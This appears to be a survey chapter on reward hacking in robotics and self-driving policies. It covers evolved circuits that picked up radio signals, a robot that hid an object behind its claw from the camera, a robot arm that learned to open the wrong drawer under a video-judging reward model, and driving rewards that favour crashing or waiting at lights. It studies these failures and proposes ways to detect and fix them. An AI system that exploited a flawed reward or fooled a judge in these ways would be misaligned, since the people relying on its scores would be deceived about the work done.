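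### The circuit that became a radio

The strongest evidence that gaming is still possible with real physics comes from electronics. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Engineers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor and a resistor. Layzell wanted a computer to find a circuit that oscillated at 25 kilohertz without capacitors.

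The equipment was a board with ten transistors and a grid of electronic switches that could connect them in different ways. A genetic algorithm generated lists of switch settings, kept those that scored well, and combined and altered them to produce the next generation. The computer tested every candidate as a real circuit. It set the switches in less than a millisecond, waited 5 milliseconds for the measuring equipment to settle, and then took 20 readings of the output over 2 milliseconds.

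The score played the part of a reward. For an output frequency f above 60 hertz, it was

score = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the strength of the output signal, k is a constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among the readings. The second term favours a steady frequency close to the target. At or below 60 hertz, the score was simply a. Layzell had to reward signal strength even when the signal was only noise, because a random arrangement of transistors almost never oscillates and the search would otherwise have had nothing to build on.

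Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators that came within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory rather than oscillating stably, and those signals were steady enough during the 2 milliseconds of measurement to earn a good score. Copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and an open switch gave the circuit the very high input resistance it needed to pick up such faint signals. The output voltage of many of these circuits rose when someone brought a hand near.

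Layzell wanted a circuit that generated its own oscillation, but the score depended on the signal at the output and did not account for where it came from or whether it would last. A circuit that amplified radio waves from a computer therefore also scored well. This involved no error in the physics, because the radio waves and their amplification were real and the instruments measured the output correctly.

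Other circuits in these experiments depended on their surroundings without gaming the score. Some stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier work, circuits had been grounded through the oscilloscope measuring them and stopped working without it. Such circuits did what Layzell wanted in the conditions he tested but failed when those conditions changed, so the fault was that the tests were too narrow.

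Bird and Layzell conclude that a simulated circuit can respond only to influences that its programmers have included, and that nobody would have included radio waves from a neighbouring computer. Real hardware therefore removes exploits that depend on false physics but makes others possible, because the search can exploit any physical influence on the measurement. Shielding the board from radio signals or measuring for longer might have blocked this exploit, but the experimenters would have had to anticipate it.

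### Driving backwards along the path

In *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew (2004) ran the Sarsa learning algorithm on board a small Lego robot and gave it two tasks, with differing results. The path-following task became an example of specification gaming. The robot was supposed to drive forwards along a path, but it learned to collect the reward by zigzagging backwards.

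The physical robot did stay on the path, but its reward did not distinguish driving forwards from shuffling in reverse. A more accurate simulator or a better motor would not have changed that. A reward for progress in a required direction, like the Open Ant's, would have ruled out movement the wrong way along the path. The Open Ant's reward does not depend on which way the body faces, so a designer who cared about that would have to measure it too.

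### Two kinds of error

Both kinds of error can occur in the same training run, and simple accounting separates them. Let R̂ be the proxy reward and R the intended one, measured on the same scale. The amount by which a policy's simulated score overstates its real worth is

J_sim(R̂) − J_real(R) = [J_sim(R̂) − J_real(R̂)] + [J_real(R̂) − J_real(R)].

A score in simulation can overstate the value of a behaviour because the simulated dynamics are false or because the score measures the goal incompletely. Training on the hardware itself, under the conditions of use, removes the first error but not the second. Suppose that a pump-repair robot bypasses the safety cut-out. It scores 0.95 in simulation and 0.90 on a real pump with the same current sensor, but the repair is worth only 0.20 to the owner because the motor soon burns out. False dynamics account for 0.05 of the 0.75 overstatement, and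 the sensor's incomplete measurement accounts for the other 0.70.

Amigo and colleagues' experiments contain an example of each. The teleporting box was an error of dynamics. In another task, a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a goal. The reward model gave 1 point for camera images that resembled the demonstrated behaviour and 10 when the cube reached the goal. One learning algorithm, with short training episodes, settled on approaching the cube and backing away again and again to collect single points. A real robot could do exactly the same, so perfect physics would not have corrected it. (Reward models that score camera images bring further problems of their own.)

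The division also shows which repairs are worth making. If a policy scores well in the simulator but badly on the robot's sensors, the developers need to simulate the dynamics more accurately. If it scores well on the sensors but the owner is still dissatisfied, the developers have to change what they measure, because more training on hardware will only reinforce the problem.

### Does hardware only slow the search down?

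A robot that learns on hardware may game less simply because it tries far fewer actions than a simulated one. In the Open Ant experiments, training the robot with Soft Actor-Critic for 80 minutes took about 40,000 steps. Each of the 2,304 simulated policies trained for 400,000 steps, for a total of more than 900 million, equivalent to about three and a half years of walking.

A search of that size makes a large difference for rare exploits. If each independent attempt has a probability q of producing an exploit, the chance that n attempts produce it at least once is

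1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a q = 1/100,000 chance of finding the exploit, a thousand attempts have about a 1% chance of finding it, and a million are almost certain to. If q = 1/100, a thousand attempts are almost certain to find it. In real training, attempts are not independent, because each partial success makes similar behaviour more likely. This makes an exploit easier to reach once behaviour closer to it starts to earn more reward.

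Slower search does not explain the jittering gait, because jittering earned no reward on the real robot and more trials would not have changed that. But the comparison is still flawed, because SARSA(λ) could choose only among half-second movements, which would have prevented rapid jittering under any physics. Soft Actor-Critic could issue a new command roughly every eighth of a second.

The older experiments show that hardware alone offers little protection against measurement errors. The evolved circuits took less than 10 milliseconds each to test, fast enough for several hundred thousand tests in an hour, and the search found the radio. The Lego robot was far slower and had only a small on-board computer, yet it also found its loophole, presumably because backing along a path requires no rare combination of actions. Slow trials can therefore keep a system from finding a loophole only when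 the loophole is hard to reach.

None of these experiments shows how much of hardware's apparent advantage comes from the smaller search. Lupu and colleagues warn that their simulated and hardware policies are not directly comparable, because the training settings differed. A proper test would give the same algorithm the same reward, actions and number of steps in simulation and on hardware, then continue the hardware run to see whether new exploits appeared. Until someone runs that test, developers should not rely on the slowness of hardware training as a safeguard. A thousand robots that share their experience would collect in an hour what one robot collects in six weeks, and their reward would have the same loopholes.

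## Robots rewarded by models that watch video

The Open Ant's camera only had to find a printed marker, and a subtraction turned the marker's movement into a reward. Many useful tasks can't be measured so easily. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, list equipment that earlier experiments needed just to compute a reward, such as thermal cameras to follow a liquid and accelerometers to detect whether a door was open. They also tried a simpler reward for a robot that had to drape a cloth over a box, based on how close its gripper was to a chosen position. The robot moved its gripper straight to that position without draping the cloth over the box.

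A person could see at a glance whether the cloth was in place, but a training run produces tens of thousands of images, too many to label by hand. Developers therefore train a model to judge the images. Many recent judges are vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. The judge receives the instruction and a video of the attempt, and returns a score that becomes the reward.

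The robot's actions have real consequences, but its reward comes from a learned model that scores a video of them. This method shares the main weakness of rated text, which is that work can score well by looking right. For example, the model may score a pump repair as a success if the video shows the housing closed, even though the seal inside is still cracked. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a model that judges existing recordings accurately may still be unreliable once optimization leads the policy into new situations.

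### Early cases of fooling the camera

In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared pairs of short video clips of simulated robots, and a reward model learned from their choices. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The raters were judging an outcome, but they saw it from a single angle, which gave them little information about depth. OpenAI solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene that made depth easier to estimate.

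Singh and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in success classifiers, which estimate the probability that an image shows a completed task. Policies can fool these classifiers, as they can reward models for text, by reaching situations unlike the training data. To correct this, the robot showed the user, at regular intervals, the new image with the highest estimated probability of success and asked whether the task was complete. The answer became training data for the classifier. Asking about the images on which the classifier was least certain worked less well. A policy gains only from false positives, which are among the images with high scores.

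The researchers also tested VICE, which trains the classifier to treat images from the policy's own attempts as failures. They compared the methods on a real robot arm, running ten test trials for each result.

| How the classifier learned | Mug onto coaster | Cloth over box | Book onto shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, before training the policy | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With answers from the user | 60% | 100% | 0% |
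| With VICE | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| With both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The combined method needed only 25 to 75 answers and 1.5 to 4 hours of practice per task. The success rates don't measure how often the policy fooled the fixed classifier, but updating the classifier during training clearly helped.

Developers can also train a classifier in advance to recognize likely mistakes. For tasks such as inserting a memory module into a computer, *PAKT* (2026) includes near misses in the classifier's training images, with the module half inserted or touching the wrong slot, and then freezes the classifier. This covers the mistakes that developers foresee, whereas Singh and colleagues' questions also cover mistakes that emerge as the policy trains.

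### Judges for any instruction

Training a separate classifier for every task is inconvenient, so researchers have built models that can score a video against any written instruction. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained one to rate a finished attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most recordings of robots show successful demonstrations, so the team had to create examples of failure. They paired successful videos with instructions that the robot had not carried out, and cut other videos off before the task was complete.

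Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. The model estimates how far a task has progressed and whether it has succeeded. It also learned to predict which of two videos better fulfils an instruction. Some training pairs contrasted a video of the requested task with one of a different task, to teach the model not to reward the wrong task, even when done well.

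### An experiment that changes only the reward

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a policy trains against these judges. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. It counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the middle drawer ended less than 54 millimetres open and the upper drawer moved more than 20 millimetres further out from its starting position.

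The arm's controller was a diffusion policy, which produces short sequences of movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. It was first trained on demonstrations, without a learned reward. The researchers then trained all 251.7 million parameters of its noise-removing network with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that *RLHS* also used. Each run had 40 rounds of 126 attempts.

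In five runs, the reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success at the end of the attempt. In five others, it was the simulator's completion signal, which measured how far the middle drawer had opened as a share of the required 54 millimetres. Both sets of runs used the same starting policy, algorithm and number of attempts. The researchers tested every policy on the same 512 random seeds, which set the chance details of each test, and used the simulator's record of the drawers to classify the results. The table gives changes in percentage points with 95% intervals.

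| Outcome | Before training | Change with Robometer | Change with completion signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +13.9 ± 4.4 |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | +10.9 ± 3.6 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |
| Other failure | 68.7% | −21.1 | −15.5 |

Training on Robometer's scores made the arm better at the task but also much more likely to open the wrong drawer. Wrong-drawer failures rose in all five Robometer runs, by 9.2 to 13.5 points, compared with changes of −0.4 to +4.1 points with the completion signal. Three more runs with each reward gave similar results. RoboReward's larger version had a similar effect in three runs, raising success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6.

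The amount of optimization doesn't explain the difference, because policies trained with Robometer and with the completion signal ended at nearly the same KL divergence from the starting policy. The experiment therefore meets the main conditions for a fair comparison. However, it compares two ways of measuring consequences in the same simulated physics, and neither reward came from a judgment of text. The completion signal used the position of the middle drawer, while Robometer's reward used a model's interpretation of eight video frames.

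### The same policies on a real robot

Luo and colleagues then ran some of the policies on a physical Franka arm with a cabinet built to match the simulation. They tested the starting policy in 120 trials. For each reward, they tested three trained policies in 40 trials each.

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
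| Trained with completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap in wrong-drawer failures has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. All of these policies trained only in simulation before they were tested on the real arm. The trials therefore show that opening the wrong drawer does not depend on errors in the simulated physics, unlike the jittering ant's exploits. They don't show how often a policy would learn to do this if it trained on the real arm.

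### Why the wrong drawer gained

The exp(reward/β) formula for reweighting repair instructions also applies to a robot's attempts, with the judge's score as the reward. Suppose that β = 0.5 and, for illustration, that every success scores 0.8, every wrong-drawer failure 0.7 and every other failure 0.2. The starting share of each outcome comes from the experiment.

| Outcome | Starting share | exp(score/β) | Share × exp(score/β) | New share |
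|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 4.95 | 0.852 | 35% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 4.06 | 0.572 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 1.49 | 1.025 | 42% |

The wrong-drawer share grows from 14% to 23% even though the judge scores successes higher. Most of the starting policy's attempts achieve little and score 0.2, so the average is only about 0.37. As with sycophancy, weak optimization makes outcomes that score above average more common. Robometer's real averages fit this pattern: 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall.

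If the reward is instead 1 for success and 0 for everything else, the formula with the same β gives 61% success, 7% wrong-drawer failures and 33% other failures. Wrong-drawer failures become less common because they receive no more reward than any other failure.

After the actual training, policies trained with Robometer had 27.4% successes, 25.0% wrong-drawer failures and 47.6% other failures. Policies trained with the completion signal had 31.1%, 15.7% and 53.2%, respectively. The formula correctly predicts that successes and wrong-drawer failures both increase with Robometer. It also predicts that wrong-drawer failures decrease with the completion signal, but the experiment showed no clear change. The sizes of the predicted and measured changes are not comparable, because β = 0.5 was an arbitrary choice and the real completion signal gave partial credit for a partly opened drawer.

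Luo and colleagues did a closer calculation with the real scores, choosing β to match the increase in reward during training. For Robometer, the calculation predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. The actual rises over all eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. For the completion signal, it predicted that wrong-drawer failures would fall by 2.5 points, but they rose by 1.9. The formula can only change how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur, while real training also creates new ones.

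Under strong optimization, the highest-scoring attempts are again the most common. With the illustrative scores and β = 0.05, the formula gives 90% successes and 10% wrong-drawer failures, because every success outscores every failure. In another of the paper's experiments, however, wrong-drawer failures had the highest scores. The policy could choose only among 24 fixed patterns of starting noise, and it soon concentrated on those that Robometer scored highest. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

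### How the usual checks missed the fault

Before training, a developer would probably check whether the judge can separate successes from failures. Robometer appeared to do this well. A randomly chosen success from the starting policy scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85.0% of the time. But of the 424 failures, 352 were attempts that achieved little, and successes outscored these 91.4% of the time. Against the 72 wrong-drawer failures, the figure was only 53.9%, hardly better than tossing a coin. The overall figure is the weighted average of the two:

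(352 × 91.4% + 72 × 53.9%) / 424 = 85.0%.

During training, the developer would check whether the robot succeeds more often, and it does. Both checks pass, even though the robot opens the wrong drawer almost twice as often as before.

Luo and colleagues looked for the cause by scoring the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", almost every score fell close to zero, so Robometer distinguished opening a drawer from an unrelated task. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer scored higher on average (0.75) than attempts that had opened the top one (0.60). Its scores therefore reflected the kind of action much more than the object named. Robometer's training had contrasted different tasks, but Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action on another object in the scene. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*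 (2026) examines a related problem, in which vision-language reward models give conflicting rewards to the same attempt when the instruction is paraphrased.

Lee and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that a judge's accuracy on new recordings is a useful guide to the success of the policies it trains. In simulated tasks, they found a correlation of 0.83 between the two. The drawer experiment doesn't contradict this, since success rose there too. But even if accuracy predicts how often a robot succeeds, it doesn't show whether the remaining failures have become more harmful. A robot that dismantles a working pump next to the broken one could do much more damage than one that opens the wrong drawer.

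### Predicting the fault before training

The reweighting formula needs only the starting policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a test that developers can run before training. They run the starting policy once, sort its attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and score them with the judge. Training is likely to increase wrong-object failures if they score higher on average than the attempts they would replace.

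In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure could replace any other attempt. In a second task, the arm had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a decoy cube alone. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy usually replaced stacking the correct cube.

When the decoy was nearly the same red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube that was. The researchers predicted that training on Robometer would increase wrong stacks if the decoy was in the higher-scoring position. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts, while training on true success eliminated them. When the researchers swapped the cubes, training on Robometer also eliminated wrong stacks, as they had predicted. A third arrangement, which mixed near-red and blue decoys, gave the same result.

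The success rate was at least 84% in both arrangements without wrong stacks. When the cubes were swapped, the correct one happened to be in the position Robometer favoured, so someone who tested only that arrangement would have wrongly concluded that Robometer could recognize the correct cube.

The test was right in all nine of the paper's main studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. But it can only assess kinds of failure that someone has thought to label. In 2017, people would probably not have noticed a claw held in front of the camera among the other failures, if it had occurred in the starting policy's attempts at all.

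### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues also removed the reward for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, they copied the simulator's state, returned every object not named in the instruction to its original position, and re-rendered the video frames. Robometer then scored the new frames. If the arm had opened only the upper drawer, the new frames showed that drawer back in its starting position and the middle one still closed.

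With these frames, the average score of the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27 for all attempts. Three new training runs raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points, almost the same changes as with the completion signal. On the real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the repair eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%.

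Rendering the frames again without moving anything did not help, so the improvement came from putting the objects back. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than a millimetre, but 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer at least that far. Training with this rule reduced the number of successes to 25.

The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that records the position of every object. In the drawer task, such a simulator can compute the correct reward directly, so the method is most useful where developers can list the objects but can't easily write a test for success. It addresses only the reward for moving unnamed objects. If an arm hid an unfinished job from the camera, the new frames wouldn't show the job either.

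### When the reward rises and the task stays unsolved

In the drawer experiment, the policy sometimes opened the correct drawer before training, and training made it do so more often. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse result from training a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, with a general vision-language model's judgment of success as the only reward. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task in any of five runs with different random seeds. The model often reported success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut.

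The researchers reduced these false positives by changing the judge's instruction and leaving the model itself alone. They collected a few demonstrations, usually between three and ten, and cut each one into clips that ended at different moments. A second vision-language model examined the judge's mistakes and proposed a clearer instruction, which the method kept if it improved the result. The measure of improvement was

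(share of unfinished clips judged correctly) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips judged correctly).

The small weight on finished clips prioritizes avoiding false positives, but it also lets an instruction that makes the judge always answer "no" score 1 out of a possible 1.01. Once the search found such an instruction, it rarely found a better one, so the researchers repeated the search from different starting points and kept the best instruction.

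The improved instructions helped policies learn a range of simulated tasks and helped a real robot arm learn to put a lid on a pot. But the method uses expert demonstrations to set the instruction before training begins, so unlike the questions in Singh and colleagues' method, the instruction can't respond to a new trick that the policy learns later.

### Reinforcement learning on physical robots

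Learned judges can still be good enough to train real robots. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its judge helped raise the success rate from about 30% to about 90% on four tasks within 200 attempts. It is harder to determine how much is lost by using a model instead of a person as the judge.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a real WidowX arm by training the same starting policy with different rewards. In one condition, a person marked each attempt as a success or a failure. In the others, a model scored it from 1 to 5. Each result below comes from 20 test trials.

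| Source of reward | Move toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The person's judgments worked best, and a judge trained specifically for rewards did much better than Google's more general robotics model. The difference between 80% and 90% is only two trials, but the gap on the first task is larger. We can't tell from these success rates how much of the gap comes from gaming, because random mistakes by a judge also slow learning.

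Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues observed a policy learning from a judge's false positives on real hardware. Their Franka arm initially succeeded in 20% of attempts to move a bowl from a dish rack to the table. About 45 minutes of training with the reward model Robometer raised this to 85%, compared with 55% for another reward model, RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the arm had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. When the task was to put corn in a pot and then cover it with a lid, training with Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while training with RoboReward brought no improvement. RoboReward's developers had designed it to score completed attempts, so using it to decide when an attempt was complete may have put it at a disadvantage.

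Robometer has the same weakness in a different setting. Its developers' training method ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. When Luo and colleagues applied this threshold to simulated attempts at the drawer task, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed it, compared with 73% of successes. Training with the full method raised the success rate by 5.7 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 11.1.

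No one has yet repeated the controlled drawer comparison by training a policy on a physical robot. The hardware experiments mainly report success rates, which would have risen in the drawer task whether or not the policy was learning to open the wrong drawer. To find out whether training on hardware teaches this kind of error, researchers would have to label the failures from before and after training, by watching the videos or by fitting a sensor to each drawer.

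## Rewards and scores in autonomous driving

A driving simulator can directly detect whether a car has collided, left the road or reached its destination, so developers of driving policies often don't need a learned model to judge video. They have difficulty combining these measurements into a reward, which has to weigh progress against collisions, traffic law and comfort. The policy will learn to trade one for another at whatever rate the reward sets.

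### When crashing pays better than parking

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They studied ten closely, and for nine of these they could calculate the total reward for a car that drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. Under seven of the nine reward functions, the car that crashed received the higher total.

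The remaining two could still favour very dangerous driving, so the researchers asked how often a car would have to crash before parking earned just as much. Their method uses an indifference point, the probability of success at which a gamble is worth exactly as much as a safe alternative. If G is the total reward of a trip, and each trip either succeeds with probability p or ends in a crash halfway, the indifference point solves

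G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

Suppose a 10 km trip earns 1 point per kilometre, a crash loses 10 points and parking earns nothing. A successful trip earns 10 points, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway earns 5 − 10 = −5. If p is the probability that a trip succeeds, driving and parking earn the same on average when 10p − 5(1 − p) = 0, so p = 1/3. At that success rate, the car covers 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 km for every two crashes, or 10 km per crash. Any policy that crashes less often than that earns more by driving than by parking.

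If the car earns 1 point per kilometre, driving breaks even when the number of kilometres between crashes equals the crash penalty in points. A designer who wants the car to stay parked unless it can drive 100,000 km between crashes therefore needs to set the penalty at 100,000 points.

None of the nine rewards required a policy to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest reward, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a teenager would score higher by driving than by staying parked. Knox and colleagues estimated the teenager's crash rate roughly, by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37 to allow for alcohol, but the error would have to be enormous to change the conclusion. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

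Designers have a reason to keep the penalty small. Early in training, a policy crashes constantly, and under a heavy penalty it may learn to stand still instead of learning to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Of the 19 publications, 13 clearly rewarded behaviour that the designers expected to help, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. This is called reward shaping. It can speed up learning, but it can also reward the wrong behaviour. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. Some forms of shaping are proven not to change which policies are best, but none of the eight papers with shaped rewards that Knox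 and colleagues examined closely discussed such a guarantee.

All eight teams that told the reviewers how they had arrived at their rewards had used trial and error. They chose a reward, trained a policy, watched it drive, adjusted the reward and repeated this until they were satisfied. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a typical sequence on a simulated motorway. With a high reward for speed, the cars accelerated until they crashed. When the researchers lowered that reward, the cars survived longer but switched endlessly between empty lanes. The researchers then added a constant reward for driving in the rightmost lane. This discouraged the switching, but like the speed reward, it rewards a way of driving rather than a result.

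Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published policies. They suspect that designers had already removed such loopholes through trial and error, since a designer who sees a car driving in circles to collect progress reward will change the reward before publishing. A lack of reported gaming is therefore weak evidence that a reward is sound. A reward tuned this way may fit only the algorithm and situations in which the designers tested it. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers train for longer once they have settled on a reward, which would give the policy more opportunity to find loopholes it had not found in shorter runs.

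Their article turns these problems into eight checks for designers. Four can show that a reward is faulty: looking for unsafe shaping, comparing the reward's ranking of two trips with people's, calculating an indifference point, and looking for loopholes in learned behaviour. The other four can reveal warning signs, such as a reward that omits an important outcome or counts one twice. To confirm a suspected loophole, a designer takes a trip that contains the bad behaviour, edits it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and compares the two trips' total rewards. If the original earns more, the reward probably has a loophole. Knox and colleagues dislike the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" because using them blames the agent for correctly optimizing a flawed reward.

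### Waiting at a green light

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, found a loophole of this kind in a popular reward for the CARLA simulator. The reward came from an earlier system called Roach and added up terms for speed, position and orientation, with hand-written rules setting the desired values. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the speed reward for as long as it waits. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, and some policies learned to stay stopped through the green light and collect more reward during the next red. In many training runs the policies eventually stopped doing this, but the final policies still slowed down as they approached green lights, presumably to catch the next red.

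This happened in a fully closed loop, with a reward based on the simulated state of the car and the traffic light. Jaeger and colleagues kept the loop and replaced the reward with

r_t = RC_t · ∏ p_t − T,

where RC_t is the percentage of the route that the car completes in time step t. Each soft penalty p_t equals 1 if the car respects a rule, such as the speed limit, and is lower if it doesn't. A major infraction ends the run. T is then 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 for anything else. A step that completes 0.2% of the route thus earns 0.2 points, or 0.1 if the car is breaking a rule with a penalty factor of 0.5. A car standing at a light earns nothing, whatever the colour, and the whole route is worth 100 points, so no behaviour can collect reward indefinitely.

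The new reward also contains no rules about how to drive. The benchmark measures success with a driving score, which multiplies route completion by a penalty for infractions. A car that completes the route without infractions earns both the highest possible driving score and the highest possible total reward. *CLEAR* trained with a reward chosen for the same property.

Jaeger and colleagues trained policies with each reward at two batch sizes. The batch size is the number of simulated steps used for each policy update. The table gives driving scores out of 100, averaged over five training runs.

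| Reward | Batch size 256 | Batch size 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

With large batches, the Roach reward produced policies that did not drive at all on many routes, because a car standing correctly in its lane still earned the rewards for position and orientation. The researchers suggest that large batches reduce the randomness that might otherwise move a policy out of this behavior. Rewarding route completion gives the policy less guidance and did worse with small batches, but it kept improving with scale. Its driving score reached 64 after 300 million simulated steps with a batch size of 16,384.

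These scores don't measure gaming directly, since a policy can also score badly by driving clumsily. The improvement at traffic lights has a clearer cause. The designers stopped rewarding the car for waiting, while the simulator, the learning algorithm and the loop between them stayed the same.

The new reward would still fail the parking test. Ignoring discounting, a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns 0. The driving score also ranks the parked car lower, because it completes none of the route. A crash also loses fewer points the later it happens. With 5% of the route left, it loses only the remaining 5 points and the 1-point penalty, although it would do no less damage to a real car or pedestrian. Jaeger and colleagues kept the crash penalty low so that policies would not learn early in training to avoid driving. The reward and the benchmark have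 the same best policy, but this is reassuring only for a policy that drives perfectly, because for any other policy it also matters how the reward ranks imperfect trips.

When the researchers adapted the reward to nuPlan, another simulator, built from recorded traffic, they brought back a constant reward for every moment the car survives. Every run in nuPlan lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner, and without this reward, a car that had finished would have no reason to avoid a collision. A stationary car can also collect the reward, but only for 15 seconds.

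### Benchmark scores as training targets

Instead of designing a reward, many developers train on a benchmark score such as NAVSIM's. The original version of that score runs from 0 to 1 and has the form

score = C · D · (5 · progress + 5 · time to collision + 2 · comfort) / 12,

where C penalizes collisions for which the car is at fault and D is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. Yang and colleagues also describe a method that trains a small model to predict the score of NAVSIM's second version and then uses the predictions as the reward. A policy could game that model's errors as well as the flaws in the score.

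Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, looked for driving behaviour that such scores miss. The formula has no term for driving in the correct direction. To test this, the researchers shifted planned routes sideways and selected 42 pairs in which one version ran against the direction of traffic but both did about equally well on everything the formula measures. The wrong-way versions travelled an average of 8.80 metres against the traffic, yet the average scores of the two versions differed by only about 0.00002. Because the researchers chose the pairs to match, the result shows that the score can miss wrong-way driving, but not how often a trained policy would drive that way.

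The formula includes comfort only as a threshold. A plan passes if the car's accelerations and turns stay within set limits, and only 0.14% of tested plans failed. A policy therefore loses no points for driving more roughly within those limits. The same problem occurs when the scoring covers a whole closed-loop drive. In nuPlan, reinforcement learning raised the closed-loop score of the planner Plan-R1 but also increased its peak jerk, the highest rate at which its acceleration changed.

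The scoring can also remove a fault before measuring it. NAVSIM passes each plan through a simulated controller, which steers a simple model of a car along the planned path as closely as it can. This removes most abrupt changes in the plan. Zhu and colleagues smoothed DiffusionDrive v2's plans, which removed 70–74% of the jitter in heading but changed the average score by less than 0.01.

They then took released planners trained to imitate human driving and compared them with versions also trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the training rewards were the NAVSIM score or close variants of it. In the table, higher is better for every measure except jitter.

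| Planner | NAVSIM score | Correct direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive 2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive 8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
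| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

Four planners scored higher but kept to their lanes less well. Only NoRD improved on all four measures. It started from a much lower score, so it could gain a lot by correcting obvious mistakes such as leaving the road. It also chooses from a fixed set of trajectories taken from human driving, which may have prevented odd manoeuvres. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences, but it shows that training on a flawed score does not always make the unscored behaviour worse.

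NAVSIM's second version adds driving direction, lane keeping and a stricter measure of comfort. When Zhu and colleagues rescored the same plans with it, both ReCogDrive planners still scored higher after reinforcement learning than before, because gains on other measures outweighed their poorer lane keeping. In the second version's full test, which requires new plans from altered positions, the gains of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive were no longer distinguishable from zero. The smaller ReCogDrive model's score for comfort between successive plans fell from 0.764 to 0.329 on the original scenes.

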